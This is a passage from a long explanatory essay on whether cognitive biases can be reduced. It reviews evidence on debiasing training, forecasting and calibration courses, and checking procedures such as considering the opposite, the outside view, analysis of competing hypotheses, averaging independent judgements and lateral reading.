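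### Should philosophers suspend judgement?

Edouard Machery is more sceptical. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, he thinks that philosophers should suspend judgement about the unusual cases on which many of their arguments rely. In everyday life, a person with good evidence and a true belief nearly always has knowledge too, so we seldom have to tell them apart. Philosophers deliberately write stories that separate things that normally go together, and our judgement about these stories may be poor even if it is excellent in ordinary cases.

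A related argument in the 24-site study is that we ought to suspend judgement if conscientious and less conscientious people give different answers and we have no reason to prefer either group's. This is sensible when two thermometers give different readings and there is no third to compare them with. But most people in both groups may still deny that Paul knew, in which case the groups differ only in the size of the majority. Machery's advice is easier to accept for Switch, where the same people would often have answered differently if they had read the stories in the other order.

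## Trials of training: how far people learn to avoid the errors

Years of studying philosophy did not stop the order of two stories from affecting philosophers' judgments, but nobody had trained them to avoid that error. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to teach people to avoid specific errors. They call any attempt to reduce a cognitive bias "debiasing", whether it changes the person or the procedure. A better procedure, such as giving doctors counts instead of percentages, helps only where someone has put it in place, whereas training could in principle improve a person's judgment anywhere.

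The largest review of such training, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), covers 54 randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the training, with 10,941 participants. The average effect size across the 41 studies that were combined was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). With an effect of that size, the average trained student scores better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

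Even this may overstate the benefit of training. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning a flaw in the method that could skew the result, such as losing less keen students before the final test. They also found some risk that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished.

Overconfidence was among the easier errors to reduce. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Swaryandini says that most people go on thinking they drive better than average because nobody tells them otherwise, so feedback gives them information they had lacked. Judging by resemblance, as people do in the Linda problem, was harder to change. Confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge through education", according to *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the reviewers' own account of their work. Students could understand the bias and still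 look for information that supported their beliefs.

Games worked better than lectures, lessons on several biases worked better than lessons on one, and practice with feedback worked better than explanation alone. These findings are useful hints for teachers, but reviewers usually have to compare separate trials, which may also differ in their students, their tests and how soon the test followed the lesson.

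### Teaching statistics

In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett reported that short lessons on the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are a better guide than small ones, made people more likely to use it in everyday problems. People who both learned the abstract rule and studied worked examples improved more than those who did only one.

The same researchers tested whether an ordinary statistics course changes how students think outside the classroom. They telephoned students at home, some near the start of the term and others near the end, for what seemed to be a survey about sport. They asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good statistical answer is that a player needs luck as well as skill to win the award, and he is unlikely to be so lucky again. Near the start of the term, 16% of students gave this kind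 of answer, compared with 37% near the end. On a similar question about batting averages, the figures were 50% and 70%. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway put the effect sizes of these two gains at 0.48 and 0.42.

The students had no reason to connect the call with their course, so their answers are better evidence of useful learning than exam results would be. Still, nearly two-thirds of those who had almost finished a statistics course did not think of luck when they explained the rookie's decline.

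In 1991 Fong and Nisbett looked at how long such learning lasts. They taught people the law of large numbers with examples from either sport or ability testing, then tested them on both subjects. Immediately afterwards, people did as well on the subject they hadn't practised as on the one they had. Two weeks later they did worse on the unpractised subject, though still better than people with no training.

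Longer study may help more. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, cite evidence that graduate training in psychology or medicine makes people more likely to use statistics in everyday reasoning. Because a graduate degree is an expensive way to teach this skill, they tested the effect of a single training session.

### Games and videos that take an hour or less

An American agency that funds research for the intelligence services paid for their two experiments. In each, some people watched a 30-minute video about three biases, while others played a detective game for about an hour. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions from limited evidence. After each of the three levels, experts explain the biases, the player learns how biased her own choices were, and she practises on new problems. The video covers the same biases and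 suggests ways to avoid them, but includes no practice or personal feedback.

Participants took a test before the training, another straight afterwards, and a third 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. These are the effect sizes for the reduction in each bias:

| Bias | Game, at once | Game, 8 or 12 weeks later | Video, at once | Video, 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
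| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Blaming character for what the situation caused | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Judging by resemblance | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Assuming that others think as one does | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The first three biases belong to the first experiment and the other three to the second. Most of the figures are far larger than 0.26, but unlike that figure, they compare people with their own earlier scores. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so people may have improved simply because they had met this kind of test before. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) describe a later experiment in which people who had watched an unrelated video were also less biased eight weeks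 afterwards, though they improved less than people who had played a game. Korteling and colleagues also disregard the anchoring result, because people's answers to the different anchoring questions agreed too poorly.

The team that studied the games also wrote the test questions, so the lessons and the test probably matched more closely than they would in an ordinary school. This may partly explain why confirmation bias and judging by resemblance fell so much in these experiments but so little in the randomised trials that Swaryandini and colleagues pooled.

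The comparison between game and video is more trustworthy because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. In the first experiment, the game was clearly better for all three biases, even after eight weeks, but in the second it was clearly better for only one of the three after twelve weeks. People who watched the video were better at recognising examples of the biases straight afterwards, averaging 69 out of 100 in the first experiment compared with 59 for the players. Yet the players' own answers were less biased, so recognising a bias is evidently a different skill from avoiding it.

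The first game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, and the test included three others. Players improved about equally on both at first, with effect sizes of 0.78 for the forms they had practised and 0.79 for the others. After eight weeks, the effect sizes were 0.24 for the practised forms and 0.65 for the others. Oddly, the improvement lasted better on the untaught forms, perhaps because the questions about them were easier to remember. But the players had clearly learned more than the answers to particular problems.

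### Do the lessons last, and do they carry over?

Training has little practical value unless the skill lasts (retention) and carries over to problems unlike those practised (transfer). In a 2018 interview quoted in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, Daniel Kahneman doubted that people would use what they had learned, because "the world doesn't provide cues". People taking a reasoning test expect traps, but when they are choosing a flat, they get no warning that the first price they saw may be affecting their judgement.

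Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested whether the effects of training lasted at least two weeks or carried over to realistic behaviour in a different setting. All 12 studies they found tested retention, none for longer than 12 weeks, and 11 used games or videos much like those above. In most, the games still had some effect at the end of the retention period.

The twelfth used a different method. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, taught 154 people about ten biases, sometimes by asking them to look for the common pattern in different situations. Four weeks later, according to Korteling and colleagues, the only lasting improvement was in a combined score for four statistical errors, such as ignoring base rates. Of the people who had learned about these errors by comparing situations, 58% remembered deciding something differently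 because of the training, compared with 32% of those who had only learned what the errors were. These percentages rely on self-report, however, and people are poor at identifying the causes of their own decisions.

Only one of the 12 studies met the reviewers' standard for transfer. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, offered the first detective game to graduate business students in Paris, who signed up for sessions over 20 days. In the following weeks, the students worked on a business case in one of their normal classes. Nobody told them it was related to the game. Some students had played by then and others had not.

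In the case, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day or withdraw at a certain loss. The researchers based the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, with no obvious pattern. A second graph shows the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. A student who already favours racing may stop at the first graph.

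Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. Sources disagree about how to describe this difference. The article as first printed says that trained students were 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, while the abstract that the journal now displays for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* says 19%. The correct figure is 19%, as the raw numbers confirm:

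(72.2 − 58.8) / 72.2 ≈ 0.19

The 19% is a relative reduction, but Korteling and colleagues treat it as the share of students who showed transfer. The absolute difference is about 13 students per 100, and with samples of this size the true difference could be from about 2 to 24.

Students were not randomly assigned to train before or after the case, so those who booked early may already have been better at such problems. The trained group scored slightly higher on Frederick's reasoning test, although the game itself could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues therefore looked only at the 94 students who played within three days before or after working on the case, since they should be more alike. The difference was larger in this group, with 48.0% of trained students choosing to race, compared with 72.7% of untrained students.

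What the students had learned is less clear. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, which was the key to the problem. Perhaps the game had made some of them suspicious of the attractive option without making them better at reading the graphs. Sellier and colleagues considered whether training had only made students more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but this did not account for their different choices. Korteling and colleagues suspect that students learned a "trick" of looking for evidence against whatever idea they are testing. If so, the trick is fairly useful, since students who learned it in a detective story applied it to motor racing.

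Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to expect debiasing training to help people much in real life, though a shortage of trials doesn't show that training fails. Their conclusion was a fair summary in 2021, when the best evidence for transfer was a single classroom exercise in which most trained students still made the wrong choice.

### Training professionals

Experienced professionals might be more set in their ways than business students, who are used to being taught. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested 118 master's students in risk-related subjects and 71 analysts who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government. The 71 were more than half of all such analysts in the country. The training took about 40 minutes, with a short lecture on biases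 followed by the motor-racing case, this time used as a lesson. Before and after the training, participants answered questions based on Wason's cards and on finding the cause of an event. Some questions were about national risks and some were about other matters.

The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students from the start. The researchers had expected this for questions about risk, but it was equally true of the other questions. Differences in age, education and earlier knowledge of biases did not explain it. The analysts' work may have taught them to look for contrary evidence, or governments may choose people who already do.

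Both groups improved by similar amounts, although the researchers had expected the students to gain more. The analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions afterwards. Only 56 of them completed both tests, and they took the second immediately after the training. Half the participants took the two sets of questions in the opposite order, so an easier second test can't explain the gains. But because there was no untrained group, practice might explain some of them.

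Trials in medicine have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases after learning about biases, and another in which training medical students to stop and question their first diagnosis did not reduce their errors.

### A course that lasts a semester

Bishop and colleagues report much larger gains from a university course in critical thinking. They studied 397 students, of whom 113 took this course and 284 took other introductory philosophy courses at the same university. Among other things, the critical thinking course taught five rules:

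- Do not conclude that one thing causes another only because they occur together.
- Expect an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.
- Ignore money, time and effort that you cannot get back.
- Compare an option with the best alternative before you accept or reject it.
- Do not expect independent events, such as coin tosses, to even out.

The teaching had two steps. In the first, which Bishop and colleagues call commitment, students met an easy case and worked out the rule for themselves. For example, someone who is allowed to choose one of three envelopes opens the first, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the others. Nearly everyone sees the mistake, so students were happy to endorse the rule about alternatives in front of the class. They also learned a rhyme for each rule, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses."

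The second step, recognition, takes the rest of the semester. Students work through many harder problems that mix the five rules, so they have to decide which one applies. A student may readily agree that getting one pimple after eating one chocolate bar proves nothing, yet still argue from a single friend's results that an exercise programme works, or judge the death penalty by her own politics. The teacher then reminds her of the easy case and lets her notice the inconsistency. The idea is that people often know the right rule but fail to see when it applies.

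In the test, students read some facts and judged how much reason they gave to accept a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). One item said that crime in Moldova fell by 3% in the two years after a new law, and concluded that the law had reduced crime. Lower ratings are better in this table:

| Error | Critical thinking course, before and after | Other courses, before and after | Effect size |
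|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring cause from correlation | 4.34 → 2.73 | 4.54 → 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Ignoring regression to the mean | 4.52 → 2.04 | 4.74 → 4.96 | 1.42 |
| Honouring sunk costs | 5.37 → 1.41 | 5.53 → 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Overlooking alternatives | 5.38 → 2.24 | 5.38 → 5.65 | 1.35 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 → 2.15 | 2.30 → 2.66 | 0.18 |

The course had no clear effect on responses to the gambler's fallacy, but both groups had rejected that argument from the start, so they had little room to improve.

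Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered new questions about the same rules. Bishop and colleagues give effect sizes from 0.83 to 1.06 for the four errors that the course had reduced. These figures describe the whole pattern over three tests, so they don't say how far apart the two groups were at the end. The average ratings do:

| Error | Gap between groups at the end of the course | Gap 16 months later | Effect size of the later gap alone |
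|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring cause from correlation | 1.94 | 1.59 | 0.97 |
| Ignoring regression to the mean | 2.82 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Honouring sunk costs | 3.84 | 2.31 | 1.32 |
| Overlooking alternatives | 3.06 | 2.63 | 1.52 |

On this measure, the advantage had shrunk for every rule, and for regression to the mean it had fallen by more than half. The new questions may have been easier or harder than the old ones, so the exact amount of forgetting is uncertain. But the differences were still large after more than a year, and no study in the review by Korteling and colleagues followed people for even a quarter as long.

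Students chose their own courses, so those who chose critical thinking may have been more willing to learn it. But the two groups started with similar scores, and self-selection alone seems unlikely to have produced such a change within one semester. Only 28 of the 113 trained students took the last test, and those who remembered the course fondly may have been more likely to take it. At the end of the course, though, these 28 had scored about the same as the whole trained group.

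The tests are a bigger weakness. Each had only one question per rule, so a peculiarity of one story could affect the result. All the tests had the same format and came from a team that included the trained students' teacher. An email from her critical thinking teacher gives a former student the sort of cue that Kahneman says the world doesn't provide. She might well ignore sunk costs on the questionnaire but still sit through a dull film because she has paid for the ticket. An earlier study by the same team, with 395 students, found similar gains up to 19 weeks after the course, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't solve the problem with the tests.

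Another possibility is that the course taught students to reject every argument. To check, the researchers included two arguments that gave at least moderate reason to accept their conclusions. At the end of the course, trained students rated these almost as highly as before. After 16 months, they rated the two arguments 0.49 and 0.70 lower than the other students did, although about half of the 0.70 gap had existed before the course. General doubt therefore can't explain the large differences on sunk costs and alternatives, but it might explain a good part of the remaining difference on regression to the mean.

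### Forecasting and overcorrection

The Good Judgment Project tested whether training helps people forecast real events. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events around the world. Some of them, chosen at random, first received less than an hour of training. It taught them, among other things, to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases.

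Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that training improved Brier scores by between 6% and 11% in each of the four years. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, trained ones would average between about 0.18 and 0.19. The gain is modest, but the evidence for it is unusually good. Forecasters predicted events whose outcomes nobody yet knew, and the benefit lasted for months after one short lesson. However, forecasters could research each question for as long as they liked, so the results are better evidence about considered judgement than about first impressions.

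Training also made these forecasters less overconfident, according to a 2017 analysis by Don Moore and colleagues cited in Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Lower confidence improves calibration only in people who were overconfident to begin with, and Kelly and Mandel's own experiment shows what can happen when people were not.

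Researchers tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. The course includes practice questions, feedback and an exercise with imaginary bets. Suppose an analyst says she is 80% sure of an answer. She imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if she is right and a wheel with an 80% chance of paying $1,000. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her figure. Analysts also learn to assume that their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

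The test questions were about city populations. In one task, analysts gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. They were overconfident, because the true figure fell outside their ranges much more than 10% of the time. In the other task, they judged whether statements comparing two cities were true and said how sure they were. Before the course, they got 80% right but were less than 80% sure on average, so they were underconfident.

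After the course, the analysts gave better ranges (effect size 1.17) but became even more underconfident about the true-or-false statements (effect size 0.37). Their overconfidence averaged over both tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but they were still too sure of their ranges and not sure enough about the statements. The average was close to zero because these two errors nearly cancelled out.

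Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. If the course had taught them to judge how much they knew, it should have helped with both. It seems mainly to have made them less sure of everything, as Friedman's two-minute warning did with the national security officials. The study had no untrained comparison group, but a general effect of practice would hardly explain why the analysts got better at one task and worse at the other.

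Such training would probably help people as overconfident as Friedman's officials, but it could harm forecasters who are already too cautious. An organisation would therefore do well to measure its people's calibration before trying to correct it. Kelly and Mandel also note that the course covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence, so a more balanced course might work better.

### Training the first answer

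Most debiasing training teaches people to distrust their first answer and think again. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a short online version in which people answer three misleading questions, read why the tempting answers are wrong, and write down what they have learned. They then do better on a test of reflection. But people who have to stop and think can still go wrong when they are busy or in a hurry.

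Kahneman said in the 2018 interview, "You can't improve intuition", but Esther Boissin, Wim De Neys and colleagues found evidence that people can, at least for certain puzzles. In a 2021 study, they gave people several problems like the bat-and-ball problem and briefly explained the correct solution. They then had people answer new problems twice, as Bago and De Neys had done, and most now got the answer right even on the first, hurried attempt. The improvement lasted at least two months.

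The researchers published similar results in 2022 for problems like Linda's and for base-rate problems like the one about engineers and lawyers. After a short explanation of the base-rate problems, most people relied on the numbers instead of the description, even under time pressure, and the improvement also lasted two months.

The training in these experiments changed people's intuitions, which a general warning about bias may not do. But the new problems had the same structure as the ones in the training, so people could solve them by recognising a familiar type. Herbert Simon held that intuition is nothing more than recognition. Someone who has learned to spot the bat-and-ball problem may get little help from it when she compares two mortgages, just as a chess master gets little help from experience when the pieces are placed randomly. If trained intuition works by recognition, people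 will probably have to learn many kinds of problem one at a time, with enough varied examples of each to recognise it outside a test.

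## Trials of reasoning tools: procedures that check a first judgement

Boissin and De Neys changed people's first answers to a few kinds of puzzle. People can also form a first answer as usual and then check it. A checking procedure is worth using if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces, and at least one widely taught procedure has not passed that test.

### Considering the opposite

In the 1979 experiment on the death penalty, students on each side thought the study that agreed with them was better done. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared two remedies in *Considering the opposite*. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The question reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did, and a second experiment, on how people test their impressions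 of someone's personality, had a similar result. Research on the bias blind spot suggests that the appeal did less because most people already think they are being fair and so see nothing to change.

The same tool weakens anchoring. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) reports that a suggested price swayed car experts less when they first listed arguments against it. A second study found that the effects of the anchor and the arguments add together, so the arguments seem to offset the anchor's influence without removing it.

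Trying too hard to consider the opposite may make matters worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. In one experiment, 79 students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some also read who had won, with half told it was the British and half the Gurkhas. They then estimated what chance they would have given that side if they hadn't known the outcome.

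| What the students knew and did | Average chance given to the winner |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won | 58% |
| Knew, and listed two ways the other side could have won | 54% |
| Knew, and tried to list ten ways | 68% |

The students who tried to list ten ways found it hard and apparently concluded that the other side had never had much chance. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a follow-up about a football game and the 2000 American election, long lists had the same effect unless people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. The experiments were small, and journals later retracted several of Sanna's other papers, so the finding needs independent confirmation. The evidence in the table for short lists is also weak, because the difference between 58% and 54% could easily be due to chance.

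### Starting from similar cases

In the 1970s Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook on judgement. Each member privately estimated how long they would take to finish, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on school curricula, how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years. His own estimate had been as hopeful as the others'. The book took eight years.

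Kahneman calls an estimate based on the details of a plan the "inside view" and one based on the record of similar cases the "outside view". To take the outside view, a person first finds the base rate, then adjusts it for whatever is special about her case.

For example, the doctors who ran clinical trials gave their own trials a 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 13% did. Suppose that one of them starts from 13%, which means odds of 13 to 87. She then considers that every hospital in her trial has already signed up. If this is three times as common among punctual trials as among late ones, her odds become 39 to 87:

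39 / (39 + 87) ≈ 31%

She does have an advantage, but it still leaves her far below 72%. If all the doctors had answered 13%, their average Brier score would have been about 0.11 instead of 0.52. They couldn't have known that exact figure in advance, but records of earlier trials might have given them a similar one.

In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55. In another experiment, students who merely recalled how long earlier assignments had taken were still too optimistic about the next one. The optimism disappeared only when the researchers made them connect those memories to their new prediction. The curriculum expert had also known the record and not used it.

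The tool gives no rule for choosing the similar cases, which is a practical form of the generality problem. Someone renovating an old flat could compare it with all renovations, renovations of old flats, or the three jobs her builder did last year. The narrower groups resemble her case more closely but contain fewer examples. If she is optimistic, she can usually find a group that supports her optimism.

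### Mapping an argument

An argument map is a diagram with a conclusion at the top, the reasons for it underneath, and lines showing which reasons support or oppose which claims. Drawing one makes a person write down steps she would otherwise take for granted. If Bob had mapped his argument that Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years, he would have needed a box for "Jill still has the Buick", and he might have noticed that he hadn't checked.

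In 2018 Simon Cullen and colleagues published one of the better tests, a study of a 12-week seminar at Princeton University in which students mapped the arguments of philosophical texts and got frequent feedback. They improved more than other students at the university on logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test, with an effect size of about 0.7. That is a large gain for one term, and the questions were quite unlike the texts the students had mapped.

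But students were not randomly assigned to the seminar, and they also got a great deal of practice and attention, so it is unclear how much the diagrams themselves contributed. A map also shows only how claims support one another, so a person can draw a clear map of an argument whose premises are all false.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

American and British intelligence agencies teach their analysts "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures for weighing evidence. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised to counter confirmation bias. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates how well each piece fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and removes evidence that fits them all equally well.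 She then adds up only the negative ratings and prefers the explanation with the fewest points against it.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, show how this scoring can go wrong. Suppose one explanation is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The method counts only the evidence against each explanation, so it ranks the second higher, although almost nothing supports it. Ignoring support makes sense for a claim such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. But intelligence analysts mostly ask about particular events, such as whether a country is building a weapon, and a single report seldom settles such questions.

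Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British analysts, half of whom, chosen at random, had just received half a day's training in it. All read about a captured man from an invented region with four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language. They then judged how likely the man was to belong to each tribe. If the characteristics are independent, the right answer is 46% for the Conda tribe and 31% for the Dengo, with the rest split between the other two.

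Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work, which supplies the last two rows of this table:

| | Used the method | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
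| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The difference in average error could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 points better to 11 points worse, so the method is unlikely to have helped much on this task. The result in the third row may be the most serious. Someone who ignored the tribes' sizes but did everything else perfectly would have chosen the Acanda, who make up only 5% of the population. The method has no step for base rates, and analysts who are busy filling in a table may be less likely to think of them.

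The method did make analysts much better at judging which characteristics were informative. The average correlation between their ratings and the correct values was 0.68, compared with 0.17 for analysts who didn't use it, but this didn't improve their probability estimates.

Only 5 of the 25 analysts relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires, and 19 counted evidence on both sides, so supporters could reply that the analysts didn't apply it properly. That is a fair point about the theory, but an agency that adopts the method will get what its analysts actually do after half a day's training. Supporters could also object that real evidence doesn't come in exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates evidence in words such as "likely", along with reports from informants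 of varying reliability, and asked them to judge whether graffiti was the work of a gang or a street artist. Those who used the method were no more consistent than the others on any of the tests. The experiment couldn't measure accuracy because the cases had no known right answers.

Nobody has tested the method over months of real work, where it might at least leave a record for colleagues to criticise. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that American agencies strongly promoted such techniques but had done little to measure whether they improved analysis.

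### Averaging independent judgements

Mandel and colleagues got more accurate answers from the same 50 analysts without asking them to do anything more. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% were each lowered by 5 points. The adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts then reduced it to 9, a total improvement of 61%.

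Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. If one person guesses too low and another too high, the average is closer to the truth than at least one of them. An exact rule says how much averaging gains:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and their own average, so it measures how much people disagree. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105.

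- The squared error of the average is (105 − 100)² = 25.
- The two squared errors are 20² = 400 and 30² = 900, which average 650.
- Each guess is 25 away from 105, so the variance is 25² = 625.

And 650 − 625 = 25, as the rule requires.

To see why the rule always holds, let T be the true value, x one person's estimate and m the average of all the estimates. Each person's error has two parts:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

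Squaring this gives (x − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(x − m)(m − T). The last term disappears when we average over everyone, because the differences from an average add up to zero. This leaves the variance plus the squared error of the average.

Because the variance of the guesses can't be negative, the squared error of their average is never larger than the average of their squared errors. The average can still be worse than the best guess. If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 130, the average is 120, which is further off than the first guess. But people often can't tell beforehand who will guess best.

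Both of those guesses are too high, and averaging can't correct an error that everyone shares. Suppose that people's estimates are 10 too high on average and also scatter around that level, independently of one another, with a standard deviation of 20. The expected squared error of an average of n people is then

10² + 20²/n

| Number of people | From the shared bias | From scatter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
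| 1 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 25 | 100 | 16 | 116 |
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 104 |

Adding people to a group reduces scatter but not bias, and the first few people account for most of the reduction. The British analysts' answers followed much the same pattern. Groups of two were reliably more accurate than individuals, and groups of three were reliably more accurate than groups of two, but adding one more person to a larger group made no clear difference.

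Much of the 61% improvement came from removing wild answers. When Mandel and colleagues applied the same steps to random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount. Random answers that add up to 100% average 25% for each tribe, and someone who knew nothing and answered 25% four times would have had an average error of about 14 points. The analysts' pooled error was 9 points, so they did know something. Larger groups of analysts also ranked the four tribes more accurately, while larger groups of random numbers did not.

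A crowd's estimate can be accurate when individual errors fall on both sides of the truth. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on 787 guesses at the weight of meat from an ox at a livestock show. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. But most of the students who estimated the length of the Mississippi without seeing an anchor guessed far too low. Asking thousands more students like them would have made the group's estimate more precise, but it would still have been too low.

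People can also lose the benefit by talking too soon. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, students in Zurich answered factual questions several times, and some saw other people's answers between attempts. The estimates of those who did became more alike, but the group did not become more accurate. A committee can avoid this if its members write down their estimates before anyone speaks. Discussion can still help afterwards, particularly when someone can prove the answer, as in Wason's card task.

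For probabilities, the rule guarantees that an average forecast has a Brier score at least as good as the average score of the individual forecasts. But the average may be too close to 50%. Suppose that two doctors both start from a 50% chance that a patient has an infection, and each sees a different, independent sign that raises it to 80%. The average is 80%, but someone who knew about both signs would say 94%, because each sign multiplies the odds by 4, which raises them from even to 16 to 1. The Good Judgment Project allowed for this by moving its averaged forecasts closer to 0% or 100%.

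A person can average two of her own guesses. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler reported that this helps a little, and more if she waits three weeks before guessing again. Even then she gains only about a third as much as she would from averaging with a second person's guess, presumably because most of her errors are the same both times. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found in 2009 that people gained more from a second guess if they first assumed their original guess was wrong and thought of reasons why, which combines averaging with considering the opposite.

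### Checking a source by leaving the page

Averaging several readers' opinions of a misleading web page won't help if its professional appearance has fooled them all. Professional fact-checkers spend little time on the page itself and instead open a new tab to look up what others say about the author or organisation, a habit that Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew named lateral reading. The website of the American College of Pediatricians, for instance, looks like that of a major medical body, but a short search shows that the college is a small group that broke away from the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics.

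*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of four ways to teach people to evaluate sources, with 17,120 participants in total. The average effect size was 0.42. It was 0.55 for lateral reading and between 0.35 and 0.42 for the other three methods, which involve studying a document's origin more closely or comparing several documents. It is uncertain whether lateral reading works better than the other three combined, because the difference was statistically significant only at the researchers' lenient 10% threshold, not at the usual 5%.

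Results also varied so much that Fendt and colleagues estimate a new study of this kind could find anything from a small harm (−0.33) to a very large benefit (1.17). Judging whether a source is credible matters more for deciding what to believe than searching does, but across all four approaches people improved less at judging credibility (0.29) than at searching (0.51).

Lateral reading fails when the search leads to other bad sources. Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who searched online to check recent false news stories became more likely to believe them, especially when the search returned unreliable sites. The participants were checking a story rather than its publisher, but people who look up an obscure publisher may have the same trouble. They still have to judge which search results to trust, and they may do that by intuition.

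### Noticing when to use a tool

Training takes most of its time in advance, while most tools are quicker to learn but take time whenever they are used. The critical thinking course that Bishop and colleagues studied lasted a semester, but a student who has learned to ignore sunk costs can do so in a moment. Fendt and colleagues cite a lesson in lateral reading that took 15 minutes. The user of a tool also has to recognise when she needs it, which the procedure doesn't cover. The curriculum expert needed no instruction in the outside view, but he did need someone to ask him the question. Fendt and colleagues suggest teaching people when to use each way of checking a source.

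Feeling unsure is a poor signal that a judgement needs checking, because people can be confident and wrong. An event the person can't miss, such as signing a contract or forwarding an article, is a more dependable signal. An organisation can also make the check routine, for instance with a form on which staff enter the base rate before their forecast. Staff then don't have to notice when a check is needed, but whoever designs the form has to choose a tool that works.
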